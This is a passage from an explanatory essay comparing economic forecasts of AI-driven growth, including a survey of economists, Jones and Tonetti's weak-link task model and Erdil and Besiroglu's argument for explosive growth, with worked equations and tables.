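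The survey's result is also partly due to how little its economists expected AI to affect growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate and 3.3 percent in the rapid. Moving 13 points of probability to the rapid scenario therefore raises expected growth by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Their forecasts within the rapid scenario varied much more, from 2.9 percent at the lower quartile to 4.5 percent at the upper. For people who expect 30 percent growth from very capable AI, the same shift in probability would raise expected growth by more than 3 points, so the chance of getting such AI would be a major source of disagreement.

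The scenarios also stop in 2030. Two participants could agree on AI's abilities in that year but expect very different AI by 2045, and the decomposition would still count their disagreement as one about economics. The forecasts for 2025–2029 avoid most of this problem, but that period ends before AI has to reach the level described in the scenarios. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the scenarios differently, but think this had a limited effect.

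Cunningham and Karger can both be partly right. Published estimates differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about the AI itself, but economists still disagree about its effects when those assumptions are roughly the same.

### The reasons they gave

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technologies take time to be adopted, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, adds that some expected uneven gains because the need for human labour would hold back some sectors.

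They also listed physical bottlenecks, including the supply of energy and chips and the time needed to build data centres, power plants and robot factories. Economists' median forecast was that AI would use 15 percent of US electricity in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with about 1 percent in 2024. AI experts and superforecasters expected 19.5 percent. An industry that large would need a lot of construction, though spread over 25 years. The respondents' comments don't establish how tight these limits are.

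Economists also gave reasons that had little to do with AI, including ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none had. For the rapid scenario, some also considered that social unrest, a large exit from the workforce or a catastrophe caused by AI could reduce output.

The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 stressed scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh the demographic and political obstacles. Some thought US GDP might stop being a useful measure in such a world, and others thought the United States might not exist.

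### Whether they accepted the premise

A conditional forecast is useful only if people reason from the condition, and Karger and colleagues found that some participants did not. These participants usually assumed faster progress in cognitive AI and slower progress in robots than the scenarios described, so they were forecasting something closer to cognitive automation than to full automation.

The economists' other answers also imply surprisingly little use of AI. In the rapid scenario, they expected people to use generative AI in 62 percent of working hours by 2050, two decades after AI had surpassed humans at most tasks. Superforecasters expected only 33 percent. The median economist expected 55 percent of adults to still be in the labour force and workers to still receive 45 percent of output. The survey's instructions allowed for slow adoption, but these answers mean that the low growth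 forecasts depend on adoption remaining slow for a long time.

The median forecasts do not fit together easily. Economists expected labour productivity to grow by 4.0 percent a year and output by 3.5 percent, so hours worked would fall by about 0.5 percent a year. They also expected TFP to grow by 2.5 percent. With weights of 45 percent on labour and 55 percent on capital, growth accounting gives

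3.5 = 2.5 + 0.45 × (−0.5) + 0.55 × *k*

where *k* is the growth of capital. Solving for *k* gives about 2.2 percent a year, which is slower than the growth of output and slower than the 2.7 percent at which US business capital grew in 2025. It would be odd for investment to weaken while firms had every reason to build robots and data centres, unless bottlenecks were severe. The medians come from different people's answers and need not be consistent, so this is only a rough check. Still, if capital had kept pace with output, the same TFP and labour forecasts would have implied growth of about 5 percent.

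Bayesian Investor suspects that many participants imagined AI improving until 2030 and then more or less stopping. He quotes an economist who argued that growth would be fast while industries adopted AI and would fall once they had all done so. This argument describes a level effect, and it is sound if AI only makes existing work more efficient. Bayesian Investor objects that human-level AI would keep adding workers, as rapid population growth does. His own median forecast for growth in 2030–2050 was 32 percent a year, with a 10th percentile of 11 percent and a 90th of 85 percent. He thinks the speed at which factories can build robots will limit growth, but to a rate well above 20 percent.

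He also doubts that the adoption lag is independent of AI's abilities. Existing firms might take decades to reorganise, but AI systems could run new firms that were never organised around people. This weakens the comparison with electrification, though building factories, getting permits and finding customers would still slow the new firms down.

### Base rates and forecasting records

Good forecasters usually start from base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases. The 150-year record of steady US growth is a strong base rate, and it has been a better guide than the curves that Adams and von Foerster extrapolated. But the survey's interface displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that participants may have relied on it too heavily.

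For the forecasts with no scenario specified, it is reasonable to start from past growth, because AI might disappoint. Even so, the 2.5 percent growth that economists expected for 2045–2049 looks low beside an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Karger and colleagues. The median estimate in that survey was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. The case for starting from past US growth is weaker in the rapid scenario, because the entire US record comes from an economy that needed human workers for nearly everything, and participants were asked to suppose that this had changed. The longer record, in which growth sped up as populations grew, might be a better guide. Bayesian Investor relies on that record, using Hanson's account of successive growth eras, and it led him to a forecast more than ten times the median.

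Past accuracy does not show whose growth forecasts to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks, including those from AI, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered at most three years, whereas the growth forecasts extend two decades ahead, to conditions nobody has experienced.

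Views on AI progress can also change without affecting growth forecasts. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought the rapid scenario more likely than participants in the main survey did, but made similar economic forecasts. This is consistent with most respondents expecting only a small difference between scenarios. Faster AI progress may therefore not bring the forecasts closer together until its effects appear in economic data.

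### The dispute in October 2026

According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), roughly four in five respondents in every group of a later Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. EconoTimes does not name the groups or quote the question. The survey asked how the world would look rather than for a GDP forecast, so the result is little evidence about growth after 2030. It is compatible with the March finding that economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 percent chance, if people expect AI to become capable well before it changes daily life.

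In a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. He admitted that the figure "sounds very outlandish" and said that it assumed continued improvement in AI, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026).

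The $44 trillion figure comes from the extreme scenario, one of three in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a technical report by Anthropic's economists. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* puts it at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices and notes that it is not a prediction. The scenario assumes that AI does nearly all knowledge work autonomously, AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and businesses adopt them very quickly.

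Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) puts current GDP at $30.77 trillion. Growing from there to $44.4 trillion in four years would require

(44.4 / 30.77)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 9.6 percent a year.

If $30.77 trillion is the output of 2025, as the use of 2025 prices suggests, growth would have to average 7.6 percent a year over five years. Both required rates are below the scenario's eventual 15 percent because growth would have to rise from its present rate. For example, growth of 2.4, 4, 7, 10 and 15 percent in successive years from 2026 would bring GDP to $44.4 trillion in 2030.

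Anthropic's middle scenario is more comparable to the survey. It assumes that AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 and puts GDP at $36.3 trillion, which implies growth of about 3.4 percent a year over five years. The median economist expected almost exactly that rate for 2025–2029 if AI was on its way to surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

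## Jones and Tonetti's model of growth limited by tasks not yet automated

Some of the economists in the survey expected growth to stay modest because parts of the economy would still need human labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn that argument into a mathematical model and fit it to US data since 1950. In their model, AI speeds up growth, but the acceleration is hard to notice for decades if automation continues at its historical pace.

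Jones and Tonetti are both economists at Stanford. Their model formalises Jones's idea of weak links, which draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones makes the same case with less mathematics in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

### How the model works

The economy in the model has a fixed list of tasks. Total output *Y* is

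*Y* = *Z* × (Σ *α*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, and *α*ᵢ is the task's importance.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set below one.
- *Z* covers improvements that raise output across all tasks, such as better product quality.

Machines or people can do each task:

*Y*ᵢ = ψₖᵢ*K*ᵢ + ψₗᵢ*L*ᵢ

Here *K*ᵢ is the capital and *L*ᵢ the labour that firms use on the task, and ψₖᵢ and ψₗᵢ are how much one unit of each can produce. The plus sign means that machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. But one task is a poor substitute for another. A car factory can use robots instead of people to fit windscreens, but it can't make up for missing windscreens with extra paint.

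If σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1. With only two tasks, *A* and *B*, and with *Z* and the weights set to one, the equation becomes

*Y* = 1 / (1/*A* + 1/*B*)

Suppose 100 people each produce one unit, and half work on each task. Output is 1/(1/50 + 1/50) = 25. If machines then supply unlimited amounts of *A*, the term 1/*A* falls to zero and output rises to 50. It can't go higher while *B* stays at 50. If the 50 people who used to do *A* switch to *B*, output reaches 100.

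At any elasticity below one, the remaining tasks also limit total output when one task's output is infinite. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the infinite task's term in the sum becomes zero. At an elasticity of one or more, infinite output of a single task would make total output infinite, which is one reason Jones and Tonetti find a value below one natural.

The same exponent produces Baumol's cost disease. If *Z* is one, the share of spending that goes to task *i* is

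*s*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ/*Y*)^((σ−1)/σ)

A task's share therefore falls when its output grows faster than the total. In the example, task *A* starts with half of all spending and ends with none. Computers' share of income in US private business has also fallen, from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

Automating new tasks has the opposite effect, raising capital's share of income. That share has averaged 35 percent in US private business since 1950 and was 42 percent in 2023. In the model, this means machines spread to new tasks quickly enough to offset the shrinking weight of the tasks they already did.

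### How much output rises when tasks become free

Suppose that tasks with a share *s* of total costs become free, meaning that machines can do unlimited amounts of them. If the inputs to the other tasks stay fixed, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, this is 1/(1−*s*). If the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−*s*) times as much input, so output rises by that factor again.

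| Share of costs that becomes free | Output, other inputs fixed (before = 1) | Output, freed resources move (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so even unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 to 4 percent. Most of the gain from automation comes as the economy nears full automation. With other inputs fixed, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies it by another five, and going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by another ten.

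These are level effects, so the growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A tenfold gain adds about 26 percent a year to growth if it is spread over 10 years, but only 4.7 percent if it is spread over 50. Two people who agree on the model and the elasticity could therefore still disagree about explosive growth because they expect automation to take different lengths of time.

AI that matches humans across cognitive work falls somewhere in the middle of the table. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for half of all pay, or about a third of GDP. The next table applies the formulas to that share.

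| Elasticity | Gain, other inputs fixed | Gain, freed resources move | Extra growth a year if it takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 66% | 1.0 to 5.2 points |
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% | 1.8 to 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% | 4.1 to 8.4 points |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% | 12.9 to 17.6 points |

The gain here depends as much on whether people can change jobs as on the elasticity. For this case Jones and Tonetti give only the gain with other inputs fixed, as if lawyers and programmers stopped working once AI replaced them. The larger gain is an upper limit, because it assumes that a former lawyer is as good a nurse as the existing nurses and that the remaining tasks also get more equipment. If people moved to the remaining tasks but equipment did not, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48 percent.

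At elasticities of 0.5 or less, the model implies that automating all cognitive work within a decade would add between 1 and about 8 percentage points to annual growth. The upper part of that range is far above trend, but none of it is explosive. These figures exclude any effect of AI on research, which could also improve the remaining tasks.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites a calculation from Jones's essay that replacing all cognitive labour, which Jones counts as half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. This assumes an elasticity of 0.2 and that other inputs stay fixed. If the freed resources moved to other work, the gain would be up to 138 percent. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog and is managing editor of the journal that published the essay, expects changes of this size to take a few decades.

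### Estimates of the elasticity

No one has directly measured the elasticity between tasks for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 in a meta-analysis, Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper bounds. When wages rise, firms automate some tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. They therefore chose 0.3 for the March version of their paper. They had used 0.5 in their January slides, and Bayesian Investor, writing in July about a later version, reports a value of 0.2.

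The argument for an elasticity below one is good, but the exact number is uncertain, and a forecast for advanced AI extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Firms have adjusted to moderate changes in wages and prices, but they have never had a third of their costs fall to almost nothing while the rest stayed the same. Over decades, they might find ways around a scarce task. A builder who can't find electricians could buy walls with the wiring already inside. The elasticity would then be higher in the long run than existing estimates.

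### How much automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain past TFP growth. They divide it into a baseline, which combines general improvements with people getting better at their tasks, and a boost from machines:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The machines' lead is the difference between how fast machines improve at their tasks and how fast people improve at theirs. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly

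1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Machines therefore improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labour. Across the five individual industries Jones and Tonetti examined, the gap ranged from at least 3.2 points in agriculture to at least 9.5 in computers.

The official figures already allow for better education, which helps explain why the baseline is close to zero. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a college graduate today with one from 1950. They think today's graduate would probably not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

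Replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving, while the worker would not have.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. In the industries where they instead assume automation stopped in 1987, the loss ranges from 20 percent of TFP growth in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles.

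This is good support for one part of the weak-link argument, that rapid progress on a fixed set of tasks runs into diminishing returns. It also shows why growth depends more on how fast AI spreads to new tasks than on how fast it improves at tasks it can already do.

### How they measured automation

No official statistics show what fraction of an industry's tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that looks up sources and writes reports. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. The average estimate for private business rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

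The accounting needs other assumptions too:

- Tasks never go back from machines to people.
- The tasks that firms automate use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people and hard for machines.
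- In the calculation that stops automation in 1950, machines improve as quickly as they really did. Jones and Tonetti admit that researchers would presumably have changed what they worked on.

The results are very sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the machines' lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results also depend on the elasticity. At 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 removes 57 percent of TFP growth instead of 87 percent, and at 0.5 it removes 134 percent, meaning TFP would have fallen.

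In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve it. In that version, they estimated the machines' lead at 5 points or more and found that stopping automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. They still find that automation was important after the revisions, but the 87 percent figure is much less certain than it looks.

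### The simulations

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The stock of ideas *Q* grows according to

d*Q*/d*t* = *qR*^λ*Q*^φ

where *R* is spending on research and *q* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra spending helps, and φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2, so new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate. Ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. The authors call this loop a flywheel.

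Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. One continues the historical pattern of private business, and the other makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. The table gives the results from the March version, with growth measured per person.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over labour | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
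| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

Income becomes infinite when nothing in the model holds growth back. Jones and Tonetti consider 2060 late for such an extreme case. The date also depends on growth having reached 4.2 percent in 2020, about double the actual trend, so it makes more sense to read the result as a delay of about 40 years from whenever the economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

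Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and several already have. Their estimate of how far income in 2060 would be above its old trend was 19 percent in the January version, 13 percent in March, and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May. In those slides, growth in the fast simulation reached 13 percent instead of nearly 10. The version that Bayesian Investor read in July also has 13 percent growth by 2040.

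Predictions for the distant future have changed much more. They depend on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (*h* + *x*/(1−σ)) / *g*

Here *h* is the annual rate at which people improve at their tasks, *x* is the fraction of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and *g* is the initial growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above one and eventually settles down if Φ is below one. The formula applies to Jones and Tonetti's middle case, in which people always do some tasks but their share of all tasks shrinks towards zero.

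Under historical patterns, *h* is 0.5 percent, *x* is 1.7 percent and *g* is 3 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, Φ is just below one, and growth rises extremely slowly to 19 percent a year. In January, with an elasticity of 0.5, Φ was 1.4 and growth exploded. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, which summarizes a seminar the authors gave in February, reports a delay of about 75 years before explosive growth. If ChatGPT's automation rate were twice the true one, the formula would give a long-run growth rate of only 1.3 percent. The model is therefore a poor guide to growth in the distant future.

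Growth never settles at 2 percent in any of the March simulations. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth rises for decades and then falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. They chose that rate largely by introspection. If historical patterns continue, these paths look almost the same for the next 75 years, so economic data would not show for a long time which one the economy was on.

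Even so, Jones believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links may cause the dangers of AI to arrive before its benefits, because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

### Whether the past is a good guide to automation by AI

In the slow simulation, machines keep taking over human tasks at about their historical pace. But AI with human-level cognitive breadth could take over all the remaining cognitive tasks as soon as firms were ready to use it. The simulation therefore describes an economy in which such AI is decades away or firms adopt it very gradually. It provides little evidence about how fast an economy would grow after firms had put such AI to work.

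Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related objection to the January version. He considers the model reasonable for measuring past automation but says there is nothing particularly "AI" about it. Jones and Tonetti based its parameters on more than 40 years of data, and Coey thinks the last three to five years contain important new information. AI might also change λ and φ by helping scientists combine existing ideas and choose better experiments. The model also does not distinguish AI that improves AI from any other invention.

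The March version partly answers Coey. Jones and Tonetti now include the simulation based on the computer industry, which they describe as a break with the past. They consider their two simulations extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of the two. However, they do not present the change as a reply to him, and the computer industry's record also comes from decades when people did most of the research.

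Coey's objection about the direction of research is harder to answer. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Real companies can choose what to work on, and they gain the most from automating whatever limits production. Jones himself says that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. If inventors pursued those returns, the last tasks might be automated sooner than the historical pattern implies. But people still do some tasks despite strong incentives to automate them, so the effect may be limited.

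Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, with their own investment and growth rate. Machines in the model can already replace people at any task, so calling some of them workers would not change much by itself. The addition would matter if AI workers multiplied much faster than ordinary capital or could move between tasks as flexibly as people do.

Coey's remaining criticism is that people often use AI as a partner, whereas in the model either a machine or a person does each task. Jones and Tonetti have a reasonable response, because they split partly automated tasks into smaller ones. A computer can raise someone's overall productivity by doing some parts of a task well, even if it does not make that person better at the parts that only people do. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions to the model is much easier than building them, and he does not calculate how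 much faster growth would be.

### Whether any task would stay with people

Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest simulation. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He therefore pays more attention to when general-purpose robots will arrive, which he expects around 2030. He reads the slow simulation as implying that machines will not match people at general labour until the 2040s or later.

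Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

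Of the tasks on this list, negotiation is cognitive, so AI with human-level cognitive breadth could do it unless clients insisted on dealing with a person. Rewiring a building requires a capable robot. Professional sport might stay human because spectators want to watch people, and it could then slow measured growth, as the string quartets do in Trammell's example.

Bayesian Investor's evidence for capable robots by 2030 is fairly weak. He cites two research projects on robot dexterity and the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the organisation METR, which he claims will extend to physical work. Rapid progress in software makes faster progress in robotics more likely, but we can't tell from it when robots will be able to rewire an old house reliably and cheaply.

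If he is right about the robots, though, the model gives growth close to his forecast. Once machines do every task, output is proportional to the capital stock, and growth is the sum of two rates: how fast machines improve and how fast capital accumulates. The model assumes that the economy invests 20 percent of output, that capital is initially 2.5 times annual output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. Capital would then grow by

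0.20 / 2.5 − 0.05 = 3 percent a year.

If machines improved by 10 percent a year, as in the fast simulation, growth would start at about 13 percent. As each machine produced more, the same 20 percent of output would buy more new machines, and growth would reach about 26 percent after ten years. This rough calculation assumes that the new robots are already in place at the start. But it shows that Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about when full automation will happen, since they too find that growth explodes once machines take over the last human tasks.

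Even then, Bayesian Investor expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth. The model has no such limits because its only inputs are labour and capital, and the economy can always turn part of its output into more capital, with no separate constraint for power stations, chip plants or building permits. Taylor points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If the supply of any of these grew slowly and nothing could easily replace it, it would limit output as human labour does in the model, even after robots had replaced every worker.

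## Erdil and Besiroglu's case for growth ten times faster

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines take over the last human tasks. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) look for anything that might prevent this. They conclude that if AI could replace people in nearly all work, growth of 30 percent a year or more by 2100 would be about as likely as not. They start from the fact that a company can use its profits to buy more AI workers, whereas investment hardly changes the supply of people.

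### Investment that buys workers

A standard way to describe an economy's output *Y* is

*Y* = *AK*^0.3 *L*^0.7

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent because of diminishing returns.

Suppose technology and the workforce stay fixed, the economy invests 25 percent of its output each year, capital is worth three years' output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 3.3 percent in the first year. As it grows, wear and tear rises in proportion, but output, and so investment, rises more slowly. Growth stops once capital has roughly doubled and output has risen by about a quarter, because all investment then goes to replacing worn-out capital.

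If machines can do all the work, investment buys workers as well as equipment, and output is proportional to capital:

*Y* = *aK*

Here *a* is the annual output from each unit of capital. If the economy saves and invests a share *s* of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by *sY* − δ*K*. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate:

*g* = *sa* − δ

Since *a* no longer falls as capital accumulates, growth continues at this rate even without new technology.

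| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 1/3 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 40% | 1 | 10% | 30% |

The first row uses ordinary values for a modern economy, so full automation alone would not necessarily cause explosive growth. To grow by 30 percent a year, the economy would have to save more and get about three times as much output from each unit of capital.

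### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that output per unit of capital would rise because AI workers would be cheap. They estimate the growth rate, before depreciation, as

*g* ≈ 1262 × *s* × *c*^(−0.7)

where *c* is the cost in dollars of the computing power that does one person's work. One estimate puts the brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ operations per second, which by their reckoning would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, each dollar of capital produces about $1.50 of output a year, and a saving rate of 20 percent is enough for 30 percent growth. If capital lost 30 percent of its value each year, the saving rate would have to be 40 percent.

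The result depends heavily on this price. If matching a person takes ten times as much computing power, an AI worker costs $150,000, output per dollar of capital falls to about 0.3, and growth returns to ordinary rates. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot. If every AI worker needed one, a saving rate of 20 percent would give growth of only about 7 percent before depreciation. But many AI workers would not need bodies, and the price of computing was halving roughly every two and a half years. Erdil and Besiroglu say they don't strongly endorse the calculation because it simplifies so much.

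### Adding better technology

Technology would probably improve too, especially if AI workers did research. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as *Y* = *AK*^β and let technology improve according to

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(−φ) *I*^λ

where *I* is spending on research. A positive φ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimate that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the US economy, so doubling research spending eventually improves technology by about 25 percent. If copying every machine and AI worker doubles output, β is one and β + λ/φ is about 1.32, above the threshold of one. Growth would accelerate with any β above 0.68.

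When β is one, doubling capital first doubles output, which doubles research spending. The research improves technology, which raises output again and pays for more research, and so on. Output ends up about 2.8 times its original level, and output per unit of capital rises by almost 40 percent. In the ordinary economy above, capital growth rises from 3.3 to 6.5 percent after one doubling. Output growth would reach 30 percent after about 30 years if research improved technology immediately, and later if it took time.

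Not every model gives this result. The models in Trammell and Korinek's review produce anything from a moderate acceleration to output that approaches infinity on a definite date. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, weak links can limit growth even when automation is nearly complete.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in any year is at least 30 percent above its previous peak. They consider nine reasons why this might never happen. On their scale, "unlikely" means a 10 to 33 percent chance that the objection blocks explosive growth, and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent.

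| Objection | What would block explosive growth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Restrictions that last for decades across much of the world | Unlikely |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | β below about 0.68, or investment that adjusts much more slowly than the economy grows | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Gains spread very thinly, such as a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years | Unlikely |
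| AI that is hard to control | People still needed for about 25% of tasks, with an elasticity of about one-third | Unlikely |
| Faulty statistics | Large errors that consistently understate growth | Unlikely |
| Research harder than expected | λ/φ + β below one, and AI workers too expensive to produce fast growth by numbers alone | Very unlikely |
| Preference for human service | At least 25% of tasks reserved for people, an elasticity of one-third or less, and a slow transition | Very unlikely |
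| No acceleration from past technologies | AI that, like them, cannot replace labour broadly | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits | Limits close to present levels of production | Very unlikely |

The fourth and seventh objections involve the same numbers. If people must do 25 percent of tasks and the elasticity is one-third, automating the rest raises output about eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as a plausible block to explosive growth under one objection and as compatible with it under the other. Either can be right, because an eightfold rise means growth of 30 percent a year if it takes eight years but only 11 percent if it takes twenty. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an elasticity below one-third implausible. Jones and Tonetti later chose 0.3, but this makes little difference here, because output still rises about sevenfold.

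The speed of automation matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the transition from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation to take at most 30 to 40 years. They say even steady automation would end in very fast growth, since the largest gains come last. Their example is an economy that automates 1 percent of its original tasks each year and so finishes in a century. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, firms automate 1.7 percent of the *remaining* tasks each year, so half are still left after 40 years and automation is never complete. Past automation fits both patterns about equally well, so it can't show which will apply to AI.

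Erdil and Besiroglu first use a rough historical base rate to estimate a 40 percent chance that a scarce input becomes a new bottleneck before growth rises tenfold. They lower this estimate because the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much solar energy as people use, and people have built on less than 2 percent of habitable land. These totals indicate how large the economy could become, but not how quickly the power stations and factories could be built.

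### Regulation as a brake

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper, lists regulation as one of the three strongest arguments against explosive growth, along with slow automation and the difficulty of controlling AI. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, which need data centres too big to hide. They could require human supervision in courts and hospitals, which would preserve weak links that AI could otherwise remove. Courts could interpret copyright law so strictly that developers lost much of their training data.

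Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such restrictions would last. Better software and cheaper chips steadily reduce the cost of training AI. Besiroglu, debating the economist Matt Clancy in the magazine Asterisk, estimated that this cost falls by about 60 percent a year, which would make a training run 10,000 times cheaper after a decade (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*). The human brain shows that intelligence can run on very little energy. If AI became that cheap, enforcing restrictions would take surveillance on an unprecedented scale. Governments would also worry about falling behind military rivals. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be less like the tight regulation of nuclear power and more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation.

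Their historical example is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This is weak evidence about AI because England wanted to keep its technology from other countries while using it freely at home. The failure of the bans doesn't show that governments cannot restrict a technology's use within their own borders. Besiroglu accepts that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification, though neither promised gains as large as AI's.

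The effect of regulation also depends on whether it postpones automation or spreads it out. Suppose full automation would raise output a hundredfold. If governments banned it for 20 years and then allowed it all within ten, growth would average 58 percent a year over that decade. If they instead allowed it one occupation at a time over 40 years, growth would average 12 percent a year. A patchwork of ordinary rules could therefore do more to prevent explosive growth than a temporary ban.

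Clancy describes such a patchwork, in which builders need planning permission, drug companies need clinical trials, aircraft need official clearance, and doctors, lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. He expects governments to update these rules eventually, but through slow democratic politics. Besiroglu replies that the potential gains would create enormous pressure for change, and that AI might weaken workers' political power by making their labour less valuable. Clancy points out that Besiroglu is assuming AI has already become very powerful. If it has not, there will be less pressure to remove the rules.

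### How they reach even odds

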